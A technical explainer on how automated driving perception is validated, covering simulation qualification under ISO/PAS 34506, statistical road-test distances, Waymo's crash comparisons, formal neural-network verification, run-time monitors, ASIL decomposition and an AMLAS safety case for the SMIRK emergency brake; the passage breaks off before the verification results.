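On 7 October 2026, ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506, the first international scheme for qualifying virtual test environments. It gives criteria and procedures for assessing the open-loop and closed-loop environments that developers use to evaluate automated driving systems. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* lists the scheme's three levels. The examples in the table are illustrative.

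| Level | Subject | Example for an automated car that must stop for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The simulation environment's results | Do simulated detection times and stopping distances match track tests? |
| Development process | How its makers built it | Do they repeat those comparisons after changing the software? |
| Usage | How testers use it | Are they running night tests in an environment that was validated only for daylight? |

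The levels complement one another, because a close match with track data is little help if the next software update changes the brakes or if testers simulate conditions nobody has checked.

Qualification can show that a test environment met stated criteria for a stated use. Developers and authorities then have a common basis for judging simulation results, including those submitted under UN Regulation No. 185, though that regulation's own requirements still apply. Qualification cannot show that a car is safe, because ISO excludes the driving system's performance from the scope. The scheme is for automated driving systems and does not cover driver-assistance functions such as SMIRK's emergency brake, but test tools for those functions can still need qualification under ISO 26262. ASAM's *The trustworthiness of test environments* explains that developers must specify what each tool is for and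 show that it complies.

The scope also excludes validating individual models, such as those of sensors or vehicle dynamics. Developers have to do this separately, because errors in two models can cancel out. Suppose the simulated DNN detects people 0.1 seconds too early and the simulated brakes slow the car at 7.2 m/s² instead of 8 m/s². At 50 km/h, the errors almost cancel, and the simulated stopping distance is off by about 5 centimetres. At 30 km/h it is about 35 centimetres too short, and at 80 km/h it is more than a metre too long.

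Learned world models may need further rules. Retraining one can change how it draws every pedestrian, so a comparison with track data for one version may not hold for the next. Wayve, which contributed to the specification, told Highways News that it looks forward to seeing it develop to cover the latest simulation methods.

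## How much testing is enough?

Simulators and test tracks cover only the situations that somebody chose to test. Developers estimate the risk from everything else by driving in ordinary traffic and counting what goes wrong. But fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet can drive for years without one and still be more dangerous than human drivers.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has fatal crashes at a constant average rate of λ per mile, and each crash is independent of the others. Under these assumptions (a Poisson model), the chance of no fatal crash in n miles is

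P(0) = e^(−λn)

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After a million miles without an event, the 95% upper confidence limit is three events per million miles. This means that a car with exactly that event rate would have a 5% chance of driving a million miles without an event. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this car's rate is below the limit.

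Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to US traffic for the research organisation RAND in 2016. Human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need about 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that it is no worse. Stronger claims, and claims about more common events, require these distances:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
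|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

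Even the 275 million miles are optimistic. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so it would fail a test that allows none 95% of the time. A fleet would need a death rate 77% below the human rate to have an even chance of passing. A test that allows one death needs about 435 million miles, and the developer has to choose that rule in advance. If the developer plans for no deaths and extends the test to 435 million miles only after one occurs, a fleet at the human rate has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

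### A changing car on changing roads

The formula assumes that the car stays the same throughout the test, and retraining its DNN breaks that assumption. Suppose the 100 cars receive new software every month. Each version drives about 1.8 million miles, so even without a death its upper limit is 164 deaths per 100 million miles, 150 times the human rate. Adding up the miles from all versions gives a much lower limit, but that limit applies to their average death rate, which a dangerous fault in the newest version would hardly affect.

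Developers can recover some of the lost evidence by replaying recorded drives through the new software. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes this as common industry practice. Replay suits tests for needless braking, because the recording matches the input the new version would have received until it brakes. The hardware has to stay the same, though, because a different camera position or a car that vibrates differently changes the images.

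The test miles must also resemble the miles that customers will drive. If a car crashes 20 times as often per mile on unlit wet roads as elsewhere, and such roads make up 1% of test miles but 5% of customers' miles, customers face a crash rate 64% higher than the test measured.

### From an acceptance criterion to a test distance

ISO works through an example for needless emergency braking in an annex to the SOTIF standard. As Betschinske and colleagues explain it, the developer divides the distance driven in a country each year by the number of rear-end collisions. If cars drive 600 billion kilometres and have 300,000 such collisions, the average is one per 2 million kilometres. A safety factor of two makes the acceptance criterion, A, one per 4 million kilometres. The validation target is then

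τ = −ln(α) / A

where α is the accepted risk of passing a car that only just fails the criterion. With α = 5%, the car must drive 12 million kilometres without braking needlessly.

This is stricter than necessary, because needless braking causes no collision on an empty road. ISO therefore lets developers calculate a permitted rate for the braking itself:

R = A / (P_E · P_C · P_S)

P_E is the chance that someone is following closely enough to be at risk, P_C is the chance that nobody prevents the collision, and P_S is the chance that the collision is severe enough to count. If P_E is 20%, P_C is 25% and P_S is 100%, the car is allowed to brake needlessly once per 200,000 kilometres, and the target falls to 600,000 kilometres.

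These probabilities also need evidence. ISO's example takes them from field data, but Putze and colleagues object that the probabilities depend on the system. If the system chooses motorways more often, for instance, that changes how often the car has a lorry in front of it. They also point out that several kinds of hazardous behaviour can cause the same harm, so developers have to add up their contributions. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend separate criteria and validation targets for each hazard.

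The required distance also depends on α. The ISO standard sets no minimum confidence level. Its example uses one below 70%, and raising that to 99% would more than quadruple the distance.

### An error budget for the DNN

For missed pedestrians, developers can extend the calculation to the DNN itself. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) divide the acceptable crash rate among hazards and reserve part of it for hazards the analysis has missed. They suggest that the reserve could be based on the 0.6% of reported US crashes that fall outside a standard list of crash types. This assumes that automated cars crash in the same ways as human-driven ones.

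The following illustrative budget is for an automated car with a camera and a radar, either of which can trigger braking:

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Accepted rate of collisions caused by missed pedestrians | 1 per 100 million km |
| Exposure: encounters in which the car must brake for a pedestrian | 1 per 10,000 km |
| Chance that the DNN's miss becomes hazardous because the radar misses the person too | 10% |
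| Chance that nobody recovers, for example by jumping back | 20% |

The DNN may then miss a pedestrian in this share of encounters:

p = 10⁻⁸ / (10⁻⁴ × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.005

By the rule of three, 600 independent encounters without a miss would support a miss rate of at most one encounter in 200 at 95% confidence. Ordinary driving would supply those encounters in about 6 million kilometres, whereas testing the collision rate directly would take 300 million. However, much of this reduction in distance comes from the other assumptions. If the exposure and the three probabilities each have a 5% risk of being wrong, the conclusion can have up to a 20% risk of being wrong.

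The split also helps after retraining. Salay and colleagues note that a new DNN mainly requires a new measurement of its own errors, while figures such as exposure usually carry over. Their formula for the upper limit on those errors needs care when the DNN makes no errors in testing. It adds a margin proportional to √(m(1 − m)/N), where m is the error rate in N test images, so the margin is then zero however small the test. For 300 independent images with no errors, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1%.

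### When errors come together

DNNs process images, so developers still have to convert one missed encounter in 200 into a miss rate per image. Suppose the car can stop if the DNN detects the person in any of five consecutive images. Setting the chance of five misses in a row, m · q⁴, to 0.005 gives very different requirements:

| Chance that a miss follows a miss (*q*) | Permitted miss rate per image (*m*) |
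|---|---|
| Same as the miss rate (independent) | 35% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 100% (fully dependent) | 0.5% |

SMIRK's requirements allow a 7% miss rate, which would be within the budget in the first two rows but 14 times the budget in the last.

The dependence between errors in successive images varies with their cause. Salay and colleagues give the example of a car that misjudges an oncoming vehicle's position before turning left. Rain may disturb each image independently, but a reflective surface causes the same problem in image after image. Developers therefore need different conversions for different conditions.

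Sensors can fail together too. If heavy rain made the radar fail in half of the encounters that the DNN misses, instead of 10%, the DNN would have to miss no more than one encounter in 1,000. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) calculates that camera-based obstacle detection on slow freight trains could achieve a hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour. The design uses three two-channel units that must all agree, and the result depends on the channels failing independently. When the units disagree, the train falls back to a safe state. A car that braked hard at every disagreement would sometimes brake when there was no obstacle, which is known as ghost braking.

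Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) made a similar calculation for German motorways in *MTBF Model for AVs* (MTBF is mean time between failures). They estimated from drone recordings of traffic that cars spend about 20% of their time in situations where failing to detect the vehicle ahead could cause a collision. The perception system could therefore make only five severe misses per million hours if severe collisions were to be limited to one per million hours, about one-eighth the rate for human drivers.

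Oboril and colleagues then tested a research lidar detector on 1.4 hours of recordings and found three severe misses lasting 17 images in total. Treating every image as a separate error, they calculated one severe collision every 0.4 hours. Counting three misses instead would give one every 2.3 hours. They acknowledge that their model does not account for how long errors last. Neither figure represents a production car, since they used a single detector and assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still.

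### Ways to need fewer miles

Importance sampling means testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose 1% of encounters with pedestrians happen on unlit wet roads, where a DNN misses 10% of people, and it misses almost nobody elsewhere. A thousand encounters sampled at their natural frequency would produce about one miss. If testers instead run half of the thousand on unlit wet roads, they will see about 50 misses and give each a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. The weighted total is still about one miss per thousand, but the estimate is much more precise.

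This works only if the testers know where the DNN is weak and how common those conditions are. In the example, a miss outside those conditions has a weight of 1.98, so one unexpected miss would triple the estimate. Betschinske and colleagues found no published road test that used the method, and they doubt that anyone can describe all the relevant features of a route with a reliable probability distribution. In *Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception*, Schleiß, Hagiwara and colleagues (2022) propose a related strategy of dividing the ODD into small areas and concentrating tests where the risk is highest.

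*Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to speed up testing by making the surrounding traffic more dangerous. A real car drove on test tracks among simulated vehicles that had learned when to make dangerous manoeuvres. The researchers trained these vehicles only on safety-critical moments, and weighted the results by how likely such manoeuvres are in real traffic. They report evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than in ordinary traffic. The weights are only as accurate as the model of human driving used to calculate them, and mixed reality tests are weak evidence about perception.

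Near misses are far more common than collisions, so some researchers use them to estimate collision rates. Extreme-value models fit a curve to the closest encounters and extend it to the point of collision. Suppose the time to collision falls below two seconds 1,000 times per million kilometres, and each half-second reduction in that threshold makes the event ten times rarer. Reaching zero takes four reductions, so the model predicts 1,000 / 10⁴ = 0.1 collisions per million kilometres. If each reduction made the event only five times rarer, the prediction would be 1.6, which is 16 times as high.

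Betschinske and colleagues cite studies of everyday driving in which such predictions agreed with accident statistics and needed far less driving distance than a failure-free test. They consider the approach promising but sensitive to the choice of measure. It also suits some failures better than others. For example, a car that brakes early for everyone it detects may record few near misses but still hit a person its DNN fails to detect.

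Bayesian methods combine the test results with a prior, which describes how plausible different failure rates seemed before testing. If the prior treats all rates as equally plausible, the requirement is still 275 million miles. Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative that favours rates near zero, reduces it to about 176 million without any additional evidence about the car.

A prior can also include real evidence, such as 200 million miles driven without a death by an earlier version of the system. That would leave 75 million miles to drive if the earlier miles count in full, or 175 million if they count at half value. Betschinske and colleagues found no accepted method for choosing the discount, and they warn that even small changes to a system can greatly alter its behaviour. None of the ten approaches they reviewed could fully replace road driving.

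### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo has collected this kind of evidence, mostly while carrying passengers. In its own analysis, Waymo reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
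|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The difference between about 180 crashes and the expected 1,020 is too large to be due to chance. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, using reports it must file with the US regulator, and publishes the data for others to check. It compares its crashes with police records from the same counties, excludes freeways and adjusts for where its cars drive within each city. It also raises the human figure to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

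The comparison does not adjust for the time of day. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the comparison measures the effect on current traffic, and a sober driver in a new car would be a harder standard to beat.

The evidence is much weaker for fatal crashes. Waymo's distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure applies to an unchanged system with no deaths. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, and it reports them only as part of the total for crashes with serious injuries or worse. It had about three such crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. If the benchmark is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. This result makes a high death rate less likely, but it cannot exclude a rare type of failure that is usually fatal.

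Results from one city don't automatically transfer to another. Waymo's crash rate varies less between cities than the human rate does, so much of the difference between a 65% and a 90% reduction comes from the human drivers. A million miles without an injury crash in a new city would give an upper limit of three injury crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate in Phoenix or Los Angeles. None of the five areas has much snow, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

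An independent IIHS study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 found less uniform results, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Across four cities, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, but its rate in Austin was higher than theirs. Waymo's later figure for Austin covers only injury crashes and a longer period, so the two findings do not directly conflict.

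New software is even harder to judge because Waymo combines the miles from all its releases. The fleet drove roughly 50 million miles from the end of March to the end of June 2026, or about 17 million a month. At the fleet's average crash rates, a release in use for one month would have about 11 injury crashes and 0.2 serious-injury crashes. A doubling of injury crashes would probably be noticeable, but a 20% rise would not, and a doubling of serious-injury crashes could go unnoticed for months. The average can also hide specific defects, such as those that have led Waymo to issue recalls. Waymo says these comparisons do not establish whether a system is safe enough, and it evaluates each new release against separate acceptance criteria before using it on the road.

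## Can proofs and run-time monitors cover what tests miss?

Tests and road miles provide evidence only about inputs that a DNN has received. With formal verification, engineers can prove that a DNN's output stays within limits for every input in a mathematically defined set, including inputs nobody has tried. A run-time monitor checks the system while the car is driving and triggers a fallback if something looks wrong.

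### How a proof works

A verification tool takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a property that the output must have. It calculates bounds on every neuron's output across the set, layer by layer. If the bounds on the final output satisfy the property, the property holds for every input in the set. Otherwise the tool searches for a counterexample or refines the bounds, often by splitting the set into smaller parts.

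Take a toy pedestrian detector whose inputs, x₁ and x₂, are the brightness of two pixels, each between 0 and 1. It has two ReLU neurons, which output a weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.6

The network reports a pedestrian if y is positive, and the property to prove is that it does so for every pair of brightness values. Since x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so does h₁. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The lower bound on y is therefore 0 − 1 + 0.6 = −0.4. Because this bound is negative, it neither proves nor disproves the property.

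This bound is too pessimistic. h₁ is 0 only when both pixels are black, while h₂ is 1 only when the first pixel is white, so no input produces both values. Splitting the range of x₁ in half is enough to complete the proof:

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −0.4 to 2.6 |
| x₁ from 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 2.1 |
| x₁ from 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.1 to 2.6 |

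If the constant were −0.1 instead of 0.6, no refinement would help, because two black pixels would give y = −0.1, a counterexample.

Stronger tools bound each neuron with sloping lines instead of fixed intervals, which preserves some of the relation between neurons that share inputs. They also split the problem into cases, according to whether a ReLU neuron's sum is positive or negative. Fifty neurons whose sign is still unknown have about 10¹⁵ combinations, so the bounds must be tight enough to rule out most of them without checking each one.

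### What the tools can prove now

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

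The table shows the winner's results on five groups of problems:

| Network | Size | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 parameters | Safe advice over ranges of five inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | Same label after changes to some or all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLOv2 object detector | 52 × 52-pixel images | At least one box still reports the object after pixel changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
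| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 parameters | Same label after changes of up to 1/255 in brightness | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million parameters | Same label after changes of up to 1–15 brightness levels | 0 | 36 | 9 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on its type and the size of the input set, as well as on its number of parameters. The tool solved all of the VGG16 problems but only 62% of the transformer problems, even though VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers. These percentages don't predict success on a carmaker's own DNN, partly because the easy transformer problems had been removed.

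The traffic-sign classifiers were up to 96% accurate on German signs, but the tool found small changes that altered the label in 36 of 45 problems. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One such network classified 57% of small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for only 35% of all the photographs that the label was correct and stayed the same under changes of up to 8/255.

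A proof also depends on the tool being correct. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they do not yet require proofs in a form that another program can check. ACT, which finished tenth, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The proofs counted as correct because nobody produced a counterexample, even though ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other problems.

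### Small pixel changes and real weather

Many of these problems concern local robustness. For an image x, the tool tries to prove that the DNN gives the same label to every image x′ that satisfies

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

In the competition, ε was often between 1 and 8 of the 255 brightness levels. Real weather changes images far more. If visibility is 100 metres and the fog has 80% of full brightness, a nearly black coat 40 metres away becomes about 130 levels brighter. Rain adds streaks, reflections and drops on the windscreen.

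Increasing ε doesn't solve the problem. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, point out that a set large enough to include a night-time image also includes images no camera could record. The proof also covers only slightly altered copies of one original image. If the DNN misses the pedestrian in the original, the proof shows only that it misses them in every copy too.

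Ghalan and colleagues instead defined sets by weather and light. In the CARLA simulator, they rendered the same views of a road in clear conditions and in fog, at night or in low sun. They then considered every blend of the two images:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_condition − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1

This leaves one unknown per view instead of thousands of pixels. For four small steering networks, the analysis bounded how far the steering angle could deviate from its clear-weather value and averaged the deviations along the route. It then compared the average with the steering error that would make the car drift 67 centimetres, its full margin, in 1.85 seconds.

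The 12 combinations of network, road and adverse condition gave these results:

| Proof that the average stays within the limit | Simulated car stayed in its lane | Simulated car left its lane |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 |
| No | 2 | 5 |

The agreement is encouraging, but one of the five cars with a proof used its entire margin. Errors to the left and right cancel in the average, so the proof does not guarantee that the car stays in its lane. In two of the five failures, the average was within the limit at full fog or low sun and exceeded it only at intermediate strengths. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failures lay between the test conditions. But the cars left their lanes at full strength, so the average must also have hidden some error there.

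An equal blend of the clear and foggy images also leaves more contrast than fog of half the density would. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, a person 100 metres away keeps about 5% of their contrast. Halving the fog's density would leave 22%, but the blend leaves 52%. The team had to omit rain because CARLA varies it randomly over time, so two images cannot define the set.

### Proofs about the closed loop

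A proof about single images does not show whether a car stops. A closed-loop proof also requires a mathematical description of what the camera would record from each new position of the car. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established method can mathematically describe the full range of real images.

To verify a controller that relies on camera images, researchers replace the camera with a generative model, as *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) did for a taxiing aircraft. The model generates an image from a few numbers, such as the vehicle's position and values for lighting. The model and controller together form one large network, which verification tools can analyse more easily because it has few inputs.

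Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, applied this to an emergency brake in a car approaching a stationary obstacle from up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. For each cell, they first simulated samples to look for collisions, then tried to bound every distance and speed the car could reach.

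| Images | Method | Cells proved safe | Cells with a collision | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale | New method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, from a more accurate generator | New method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The greyscale proof took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. Most of the collisions would happen with any software, because the simulated car cannot stop in time from about 32% of the starting points, even at its maximum braking of 7.93 m/s².

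Akinwande and colleagues state that the guarantees hold only for the system with the generator, and that no proof connects the generator's images to those from a real camera. The images are only 32 pixels wide. As with tests in learned world models, the proof does not cover conditions the generator never produces. A more accurate perception network can also be harder to verify. A network with an average distance error of 38 centimetres allowed proofs for 120 cells in ten hours, while a larger one with an error of 17 centimetres allowed proofs for only ten cells.

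Engineers can leave images out of the proof by assuming a bound on the perception error. In the parked-car scenario, a car at 50 km/h needs 19 metres to react and stop. If the measured distance is never wrong by more than 2 metres, a car that reacts at a measured 21 metres always stops in time. The proof is easy, but the assumption fails if the network misses a pedestrian. If testing shows that the bound holds in 999 of 1,000 encounters, the proof covers only those 999.

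### Checks while the car is driving

Run-time checks do not require a complete description of the world in advance, but each can miss some failures:

| Check | Example for an emergency brake | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detector | A second network tries to reconstruct the camera image, and a large error suggests an unfamiliar input | The DNN misses a person in a familiar-looking street |
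| Plausibility rule | A tracked pedestrian may not vanish between two images | The DNN never detected the pedestrian |
| Diverse sensor | Radar tracks an object where the DNN reports nothing | The person's weak echo merges with a parked car's |
| Simpler checking channel | A short program brakes for any radar track that is about to hit the car, whatever the DNN reports | The radar has no track, or the wrong position |

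SMIRK checks for out-of-distribution inputs, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) stresses that this is only one part of monitoring. Developers also need to check sensor data, processing delays and the DNN's outputs. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) uses a separate, general-purpose vision model to find people the detector missed, because the detector's internal signals can look normal when it fails.

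Run-time monitoring may not require access to a DNN's internals. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) compared ways of predicting when a driving model would plan a poor path. A monitor that used the model's internal signals ranked a random failure as riskier than a random success 87% of the time. One that used only the car's state, the driving command and the planned path did so 92% of the time. Such a monitor is useful to carmakers that buy perception software from suppliers who keep its internals secret.

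### How often monitors are right

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested a plausibility rule on a pedestrian detector in CARLA. The rule required the DNN to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. In 100 difficult runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden people, the DNN broke the rule 31 times, and a run-time monitor caught 29 of these failures. In the other two, the DNN had labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue.

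The 29 of 31 looks better than it is, because the researchers defined failure by the same rule that the monitor checks. Their proposed extra rule, that the DNN must never label a real pedestrian as a statue, requires knowing who is a real pedestrian, and that information is available in a simulator but not in a car. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, which puts the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at 3.6% per run with 95% confidence. If each run lasted a minute, that limit would still allow about two false alarms an hour.

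In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) provide a harder test. They ran the driving software Apollo, including its perception, in closed loop in CARLA and used monitors to predict whether the car would collide within three seconds. The monitors gave warnings but could not brake. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it warned in about 5% of safe frames.

| Monitor | Dangerous frames detected, motorway | Correct warnings, motorway | Dangerous frames detected, junction | Correct warnings, junction |
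|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 23% | 13% | 22% | 33% |
| Safe-distance formulas (RSS) | 32% | 16% | 27% | 37% |
| Image reconstruction (SelfOracle) | 31% | 16% | 53% | 50% |
| EvoEye's monitor, using signals from several modules | 47% | 20% | 76% | 56% |

The simulation ran at about 20 frames a second, so a 5% false-alarm rate means roughly one false warning per second of safe driving, although many may come in bursts. A quarter of the simulated motorway runs and half of the junction runs ended in a collision, so the share of correct warnings would be far lower on real roads, where collisions are much rarer. If only one frame in 100,000 preceded a collision, about one warning in 10,000 from EvoEye's monitor would be correct.

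If every warning triggered hard braking, the monitor would cause ghost braking and put following drivers at risk. Drivers might also switch the system off. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore argues that a good monitor should make a system safer without making it less available, and should intervene only when necessary. The monitor's false interventions need their own hazard analysis and validation target, just as needless braking from any other cause does.

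Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but make the monitor miss more dangers. When Cheng and colleagues allowed warnings in only 1% of safe frames, EvoEye's monitor detected 18% of dangerous motorway frames instead of 47%. Another way to reduce false alarms is to require several warnings in a row. With warnings allowed in 5% of safe frames, the monitor gave at least one warning before 81% of motorway collisions, but ten in a row before only 35%. Waiting for ten also takes about half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres.

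Developers can reserve hard braking for the strongest evidence and respond to weaker warnings more gently. Yang and Wang list several responses, including reducing speed, increasing the following distance, alerting the driver and switching to a backup system.

### Two channels and one ASIL

ISO 26262 lets developers divide a safety requirement between redundant elements, which is called ASIL decomposition. Each element must meet the requirement by itself, and the elements must be sufficiently independent. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, one C and one A, or one D and one QM. The target for random hardware failures still follows the original ASIL.

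ASIL decomposition is attractive for DNNs because a developer could rate the DNN as QM and assign ASIL D to a simple checker. It could work for ghost braking, where the checker can block full braking unless radar confirms an obstacle. It is much harder for missed pedestrians, because the checker would have to detect the person by itself. Decomposition changes how rigorously engineers must develop each element, but it does not make the DNN miss fewer people.

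How the channels are connected also matters. Suppose each misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and the misses are independent. If either channel can trigger braking, the system misses one in a million. If both must detect the pedestrian before the system brakes, it misses about two in 1,000, though this also reduces unnecessary braking.

The figure of one in a million depends on independence. If 5% of each channel's failures have a common cause that affects both, the joint failure rate for the either-channel design rises:

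Independent: 0.001² = 0.000001

With common causes: 0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

The two channels now fail together in about one case in 20,000, 51 times as often as before. Making each channel's separate failures ten times rarer would lower this rate by less than 2%, because nearly all joint failures come from the common cause.

Two components can fail from a common cause, such as a shared power supply, the same labelling mistakes in both training sets, a requirement that omits people lying on the road, or low sun shining into both cameras. Even DNNs trained separately for the same task tend to fail on the same inputs. Using different types of sensor reduces the overlap, though less so in heavy rain.

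ISO 26262 requires developers to analyse such dependencies, but demonstrating independence by testing takes a lot of data. The joint failure rate stays near two in a million only if no more than about 0.1% of failures have a common cause. By the rule of three, supporting that limit at 95% confidence takes 3,000 failures of one channel without a simultaneous failure of the other. At one failure per 1,000 encounters, collecting those failures in ordinary driving would take about 3 million encounters with pedestrians.

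## How is the evidence assembled into a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The evidence can include test results, simulation runs, road miles and proofs, none of which is enough on its own to show that a car is safe. The safety case links each piece of evidence to the claim it supports, so readers can see which claims have little or no support.

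### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that someone could dispute, such as "the DNN misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres". The evidence might be a test report. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, including why the test images represent the pedestrians the car will encounter.

Developers split large claims into smaller ones. The claim that "the emergency brake is acceptably safe on rural roads" might rest on separate claims about hardware faults, the DNN's performance and the driver's ability to step in. Developers also need to justify the split, because the large claim can be false even if every smaller claim is true, for example if the hazard analysis overlooked people lying on the road.

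Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram that splits the claims at the top into smaller claims, with evidence at the bottom. Other symbols mark the reason for each split, the assumptions and the context, such as the ODD. GSN also has a symbol for claims that have no support yet.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learning component. Its six stages together produce 34 documents and other items of evidence. Borg and colleagues applied all six stages to SMIRK, their simulated emergency brake, and published the result. They believe this is the first complete application of AMLAS without its inventors' involvement.

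The component uses a DNN called YOLOv5 to detect pedestrians and an autoencoder to reject unfamiliar inputs that it cannot reconstruct well.

| Stage | What the developers argue | What the SMIRK team did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component has the right safety tasks | Assigned it both hazards from the HARA, missed pedestrians and ghost braking |
| 2. Requirements | The detailed requirements capture those tasks | Wrote numerical limits and had reviewers inspect them |
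| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Generated images from 5,028 simulated scenarios |
| 4. Learning | The type of model and its training are suitable | Trained the DNN and tested it on separate images |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data its developers never used | Had engineers from another company test it |
| 6. Deployment | The model still meets them inside the system | Drove the complete brake in the simulator |

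Besides the limits on misses, SMIRK's requirements allow at most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres. The component must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres and process ten images a second. It has to recognise upright people of any size and appearance, but not people sitting or lying on the road.

The 93% accuracy requirement comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and the team adapted most of the others from earlier research. They checked that SMIRK could meet these requirements but did not derive them from an acceptable collision rate, which is how the error budget for missed pedestrians described earlier was set. The safety case can therefore show that the DNN meets its requirements without showing that they are strict enough.

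### One requirement from data to verdict

The limit of 7% missed pedestrians within 50 metres shows how the stages connect. In the team's table of requirements, this limit leads to a rule that the images must include every type of pedestrian in the ODD. The simulator's catalogue had eight pedestrian figures, and each appeared in 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances.

The team used three figures for development, two for internal tests and three for verification, so that nearly identical images of one person would not appear in both the training and test data. But the DNN learned from only three adults, and its training data contained no children or construction workers.

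After training, the team set the DNN's confidence threshold at 0.448 to keep false positives on the development data at 0.1%. In the internal tests, the DNN missed a pedestrian in 0.28% of images within 50 metres, or 0.31% with the autoencoder. Engineers who had not worked on the model then tested it on the verification data:

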